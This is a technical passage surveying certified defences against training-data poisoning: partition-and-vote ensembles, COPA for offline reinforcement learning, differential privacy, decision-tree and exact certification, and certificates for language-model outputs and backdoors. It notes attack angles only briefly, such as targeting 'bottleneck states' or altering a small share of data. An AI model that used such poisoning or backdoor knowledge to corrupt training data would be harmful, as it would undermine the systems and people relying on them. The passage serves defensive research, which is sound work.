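The most common method is *partition aggregation*, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi developed for classifiers. For a hospital with a file of trajectories, it works as follows:

1. Split the trajectories into 50 groups by a fixed rule, such as the remainder when each trajectory's serial number is divided by 50.
2. Train one policy on each group, without using the others.
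3. At each decision, let the 50 policies vote, and take the action with the most votes.

Suppose one action has 31 votes and the other has 19. An altered trajectory affects only the policy trained on its group, so it changes at most one vote. The lead shrinks by two when a vote moves from one action to the other. Five altered trajectories can bring the result to 26 against 24, which leaves the choice unchanged, and six can produce a tie. In general, action *a* survives

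K = ⌊(n_a − max (n_b + t_b)) / 2⌋

changed votes. Here n_a is the number of votes for *a*, the maximum runs over the other actions *b*, and t_b is 1 if *b* would win a tie against *a* and 0 otherwise. In the example, K is 6 if the leading action wins ties and 5 if it does not.

Adding or deleting a trajectory also affects only one group, as long as all the other trajectories stay in their groups. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) states the general condition that a record's group must not depend on any other record. A hospital that assigned trajectories to groups by their position in the file would violate this condition, because deleting the first trajectory would shift all the rest and could change all 50 votes.

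Some systems assign each trajectory to a group based on its content, for instance by adding up all its numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by the number of groups. Altering a trajectory may then move it to another group and change both groups' votes. If an action survives any five changed votes, the hospital can tolerate five added or deleted trajectories but only two altered ones.

The policies must not share anything computed from the whole file. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) describes this problem in software that infers programs from examples. If the software draws its building blocks from all the examples, one corrupted example can affect several groups, and the certificate no longer holds. A hospital would make the same mistake if it scaled every reading by an average over all its records. Training must also be repeatable, so that an untouched group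 always produces the same policy.

Voting doesn't help against an error that all the groups share. If one faulty counter supplied the whole file, all 50 policies may choose the same wrong action, and the certificate is then as large as it can be.

### Voting on a sequence of actions

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) presented the first framework that computes such certificates for offline reinforcement learning. It compared three ways of counting votes. The first uses only the votes for the current state. The second adds up the votes over a fixed number of recent states. The third chooses how many recent states to include at each step, up to a limit, to maximize the average lead.

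Counting votes from earlier states helps when the same action stays right for several steps. In an example from the paper, six policies split three to three in the current state, and the first action wins the tie. Changing one vote reverses the choice. Over the last seven states, however, the first action has 36 votes and the second has 6. An attacker who controls one policy can move at most seven votes, which cuts the lead of 30 by 14. The choice therefore survives an attacker who controls two policies. With the flexible window, it survives an attacker who controls only one, because an attacker with two can also make the system switch to a one-state window, where the second action leads five votes to one.

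Wu and colleagues tested the framework on two Atari games and a driving simulator. The table shows results for 50 groups and a standard learner called DQN. The last column is the number of changes that an average step tolerates. A replaced trajectory counts as two changes.

| Environment | Vote count | Average reward | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | One policy, no vote | 12.0 | – |
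| Freeway | Current state | 11.0 | 16.8 |
| Freeway | Last four states | 11.7 | 17.2 |
| Freeway | Flexible, up to five | 11.9 | 16.9 |
| Breakout | One policy, no vote | 97.6 | – |
| Breakout | Current state | 60.3 | 2.1 |
| Breakout | Last four states | 15.0 | 1.9 |
| Breakout | Flexible, up to five | 45.0 | 1.6 |
| Highway | One policy, no vote | 28.9 | – |
| Highway | Current state | 29.1 | 7.2 |
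| Highway | Last four states | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Highway | Flexible, up to five | 22.5 | 6.3 |

In Freeway the player crosses a road and nearly always moves forward, so the policies agree and older votes remain relevant. In Breakout and Highway the right action changes quickly, and counting older votes lowered both the reward and the number of alterations tolerated. The single policy's reward in Breakout varied so much between runs that its lead over the simplest vote is uncertain.

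Some states are less robust than the averages suggest. Wu and colleagues describe *bottleneck states*, in which the policies disagree and a wrong action has serious consequences, such as when the ball in Breakout approaches the paddle. An attacker can target these states.

Even the most robust steps tolerated changes to only about 0.02 percent of the 121,892 trajectories in Freeway and 0.01 percent of the 209,049 in Breakout. Collecting more data wouldn't raise the limit much, since a decision made by 50 votes can never withstand more than 25 changes. Using more groups does raise it. Going from 30 to 50 groups increased the average number of changes tolerated by the simplest vote from 9.9 to 16.8 in Freeway and from 1.1 to 2.1 in Breakout.

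### Why total reward is harder to guarantee

If chance plays no part in a run and every step tolerates five changes, the whole run does too. The first action stays the same, so the second state does too, and so on. But if one step tolerates only two changes, a third may produce a different action. The game then continues from a state the original run never reached, and the votes along the original run can't be used to predict what happens next.

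To find a guaranteed minimum reward, COPA starts from the clean run and raises the number of allowed changes to the records until another action becomes possible at some step. It then takes that action, checks which actions are possible in the next state, and continues until it has a tree of all the runs an attacker could cause. The guaranteed minimum is the lowest reward in the tree.

The search must determine which actions K changes could produce. If three actions have 20, 20 and 10 votes, an attacker needs seven changes to bring the third into a tie for first, because both leaders must lose votes. This leaves 17, 17 and 16 votes, with the third action at 17. Comparing the third action with only one leader would wrongly suggest that five changes are enough. For the simplest vote, Wu and colleagues have an exact formula for the set of possible actions. For the fixed window, finding this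 set is NP-complete, so the search also follows some actions that may be impossible. The guarantee remains valid but may be lower than necessary.

The search tree grows exponentially with the length of the run, so Wu and colleagues limited the search to 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout. With the simplest vote, the clean policy earns only 4 and 2 points in that time, so these guarantees cover just the opening of a game. The search also works only if an action always has the same result. A hospital could not use it, because which patients arrive depends on chance.

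### Limiting each record's effect with random noise

Researchers developed *differential privacy* to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's data were in its training set. This requires the trained model to depend very little on any single record, as does defending against poisoning. Liu and colleagues use differential privacy in their multi-level defense for offline reinforcement learning. Each training step draws a random sample, shortens any contribution to the update that exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise. The noise hides most of any one record's possible contribution.

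In its simplest form, the resulting guarantee compares two files that differ in one record. For any set S of policies,

Pr[the policy from one file is in S] ≤ exp(q) · Pr[the policy from the other file is in S]

where a smaller q means a stronger guarantee. If the files differ in r records, rq replaces q. (Liu and colleagues' method satisfies more complicated versions of this formula, but the argument is similar.)

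Now let S be all the policies that choose a given action in a given state. Suppose that 80 percent of randomly trained policies choose that action and 10 percent choose the runner-up. After r alterations, the action's share is at least 0.8 · exp(−rq) and the runner-up's is at most 0.1 · exp(rq). The action stays ahead as long as exp(2rq) is below 8. With q = 0.1, it survives ten altered records but might not survive eleven.

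The same formula limits the loss of reward. If rewards are never negative, the average reward after r alterations is at least exp(−rq) times the clean average. With q = 0.1 and six altered records, that is about 55 percent of the clean average. Computing this bound doesn't require a tree of possible runs, so it also works for long tasks, continuous actions and environments with chance events. However, the average also covers the random noise in training, so a single trained policy can do worse.

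Liu and colleagues estimate the clean average from ten test games for each of 50 policies, 500 in total. To reach 99.9 percent confidence, they subtract a safety margin of about 9 percent of the largest possible reward. The formula for this margin assumes 500 independent results, but games played by the same policy share its strengths and weaknesses. With 50 independent results, the margin would be about 28 percent. The reward guarantees are therefore probably somewhat too optimistic if the policies differ much.

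### Trajectories, transitions and the comparison with COPA

The defense has two versions. The *transition-level* version limits how much each transition contributes to training, and its certificate covers up to a given number of altered transitions. The *trajectory-level* version limits the combined contribution of each whole trajectory, and its certificate covers up to a given number of altered trajectories, however many of their transitions are false. A hospital concerned about interference during data collection needs the trajectory-level version.

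For the same guaranteed reward, the transition version tolerated about ten times as many altered transitions as the trajectory version tolerated altered trajectories. But each trajectory in these tests contained roughly 500 to 2,000 transitions, so the trajectory version covers more altered transitions in total if they all fall within a few trajectories.

The next table shows results for DQN, with COPA limited to its simplest vote. The last two columns give the number of changes that an average step tolerates. They differ from the earlier figures for COPA partly because Liu and colleagues used different datasets.

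| Game | Training | Clean reward | Transitions | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No noise | 20.1 | – | – |
| Freeway | Noise 1 | 16.9 | 128.1 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | Noise 2 | 16.6 | 145.5 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Noise 3 | 16.0 | 160.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | – | 10.1 |
| Breakout | No noise | 385.4 | – | – |
| Breakout | Noise 1 | 366.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | Noise 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
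| Breakout | Noise 2 | 268.4 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | – | 6.6 |

The fairest comparison is between versions with similar clean rewards. In Freeway, training with noise 2 tolerated nearly six times as many altered trajectories as COPA. In Breakout, training with noise 1.5 tolerated only slightly more than COPA.

Liu and colleagues also report a much larger gap for total reward. In Freeway, they guarantee at least half the clean reward with 7.17 percent of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008 percent for COPA. These percentages seem to refer to different datasets. Liu and colleagues had 976 Freeway trajectories, and 0.008 percent of that is less than a tenth of one trajectory. COPA's own experiments used 121,892 trajectories, of which 0.008 percent is about ten. If COPA's figure refers to that dataset, the comparison is about 70 trajectories against 10, a ratio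 of 7 instead of 900. The two counts are still not directly comparable, because COPA's guarantee covers one short run with certainty, while the other covers an average with high confidence.

### Reasoning about every possible file at once

Another approach keeps a single model and works out what it could have learned from any file the attacker might have produced. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) does this for decision trees, which classify a case by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. In its small example, an attacker may have added up to two of 13 points, each white or black. Checking every possibility means training 92 trees, one for each way of removing at most two points.

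The tool Antidote does the calculation once, using ranges instead of single numbers. The best question sends nine points to the same side as the new case, seven white and two black. Removing two points leaves a white share between 71 percent (five of seven), if both are white, and 100 percent, if both are black. The tree therefore answers white in every case.

On a task with 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, Antidote proved that 38 of 100 test answers would survive 64 poisoned images, or about 0.5 percent of the data. Checking these cases one by one would have required training more than 10¹⁷⁴ trees. The method is *sound*, meaning that its proofs are always right. It is not *complete*, because the ranges it computes can become too wide to prove anything, so some of the other 62 answers may be just as safe.

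In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) wrote the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem. Solving it finds the worst possible attack and proves that no worse one exists. So far this works only for small linear models, and the result holds for one fixed starting point and order of the data. Exact answers are hard to get even for simple models. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that finding the smallest set of label changes that flips a linear classifier's prediction is NP-complete.

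### Certificates that look inside the models

Ordinary voting certificates assume that one altered record can change a policy's vote, which is often too pessimistic. Suppose ten models vote unanimously, and changing any one model's vote takes 40 false labels. An attacker then needs 200 false labels to produce a tie, but the ordinary certificate covers only four or five.

In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many false labels each model can withstand and combine the results. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the median correct answer survived 219 false labels when the training data was split into 10 groups and 173 when it was split into 1,000. Fewer groups were better when training strongly penalized complicated models, which makes each model robust by itself.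 A single model trained on all the data kept some certified answers with up to 1,000 false labels, or 2 percent of the training set, while Levine and Feizi's voting certificate covered no answer beyond 500.

Splitting the data may therefore be unnecessary when a single model is already hard to mislead. But the method covers only false labels, and its proofs are exact only for infinitely wide networks. The network in the CIFAR-10 test had no nonlinear layer, so it was in effect a linear model on ready-made image features.

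*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends certificates to language models and to attackers who seek a particular harmful output. Language models write one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and a changed token affects all later ones, just as a changed action leads to new states. The paper distinguishes *stability*, where no token changes, from *validity*, where an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity can survive more alterations, because the attacker has to gather enough votes for one specific token. The paper certified the validity of an agent's tool calls with up to 0.5 percent of the dataset altered, but consulting every model for each token is slow.

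*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) covers attackers who adapt while the system learns, whereas earlier certificates assume the attacker alters the data all at once. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) applies differential privacy to backdoors.

### The gap for predict-then-optimize systems

There seems to be no published certificate that protects a predict-then-optimize system against several altered training records. The closest result is the margin bound from Zhang and colleagues, which covers the deletion of only one record from a linear regression.

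A delivery firm could use partition and voting directly if it only had to choose between two routes. With millions of possible delivery plans, 50 models might choose 50 slightly different ones, and no plan would lead by enough votes to give a useful guarantee. The firm could instead train 51 predictors on separate groups of records and use the median forecast for each road. Altering records in k groups moves a median by at most k places in the sorted list of forecasts, which gives a range for each road's median forecast. If the plan comes from a linear program, it stays optimal as long as no reduced cost can turn negative within these ranges. The ranges allow every road to take its worst value at once, so this certificate would probably be conservative, and nobody appears to have tested it.

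### What the guarantees cost

Partition and voting leaves each policy with little data. If a hospital divides 1,000 trajectories into 50 groups, each policy learns from only 20. If 30 of the trajectories involve a rare kind of patient, at least 20 policies are trained without one, yet they still vote on how to treat those patients. In Liu and colleagues' tests, COPA lowered the clean reward by 18 percent in Freeway and 15 percent in Breakout compared with training without noise. Differential privacy lets each policy learn from the whole file, but the noise lowered the reward by a similar amount, and by 30 percent in Breakout at the highest noise level.

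Both methods trained 50 policies in these experiments. Decisions also take longer than with a single policy. With the flexible window, COPA needed 79 seconds for a Freeway game that a single policy finished in 2.5 seconds.

The certified sizes are also small compared with known attacks. The attack on rare sequences described earlier cut returns by more than 80 percent by altering 1 percent of the data. In Liu and colleagues' Freeway dataset of 2 million transitions, 1 percent is 20,000 transitions, while the certificate with noise 2 covers about 146 at an average step. In Breakout, with noise 1.5, it covers about 8. Counting trajectories instead of transitions doesn't help, because 20,000 altered transitions could be spread over all 976 trajectories. Certificates of this size can protect a hospital against an outsider who adds a few false episodes, but not against an insider who can rewrite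 the database or a faulty sensor that affects every day's records.
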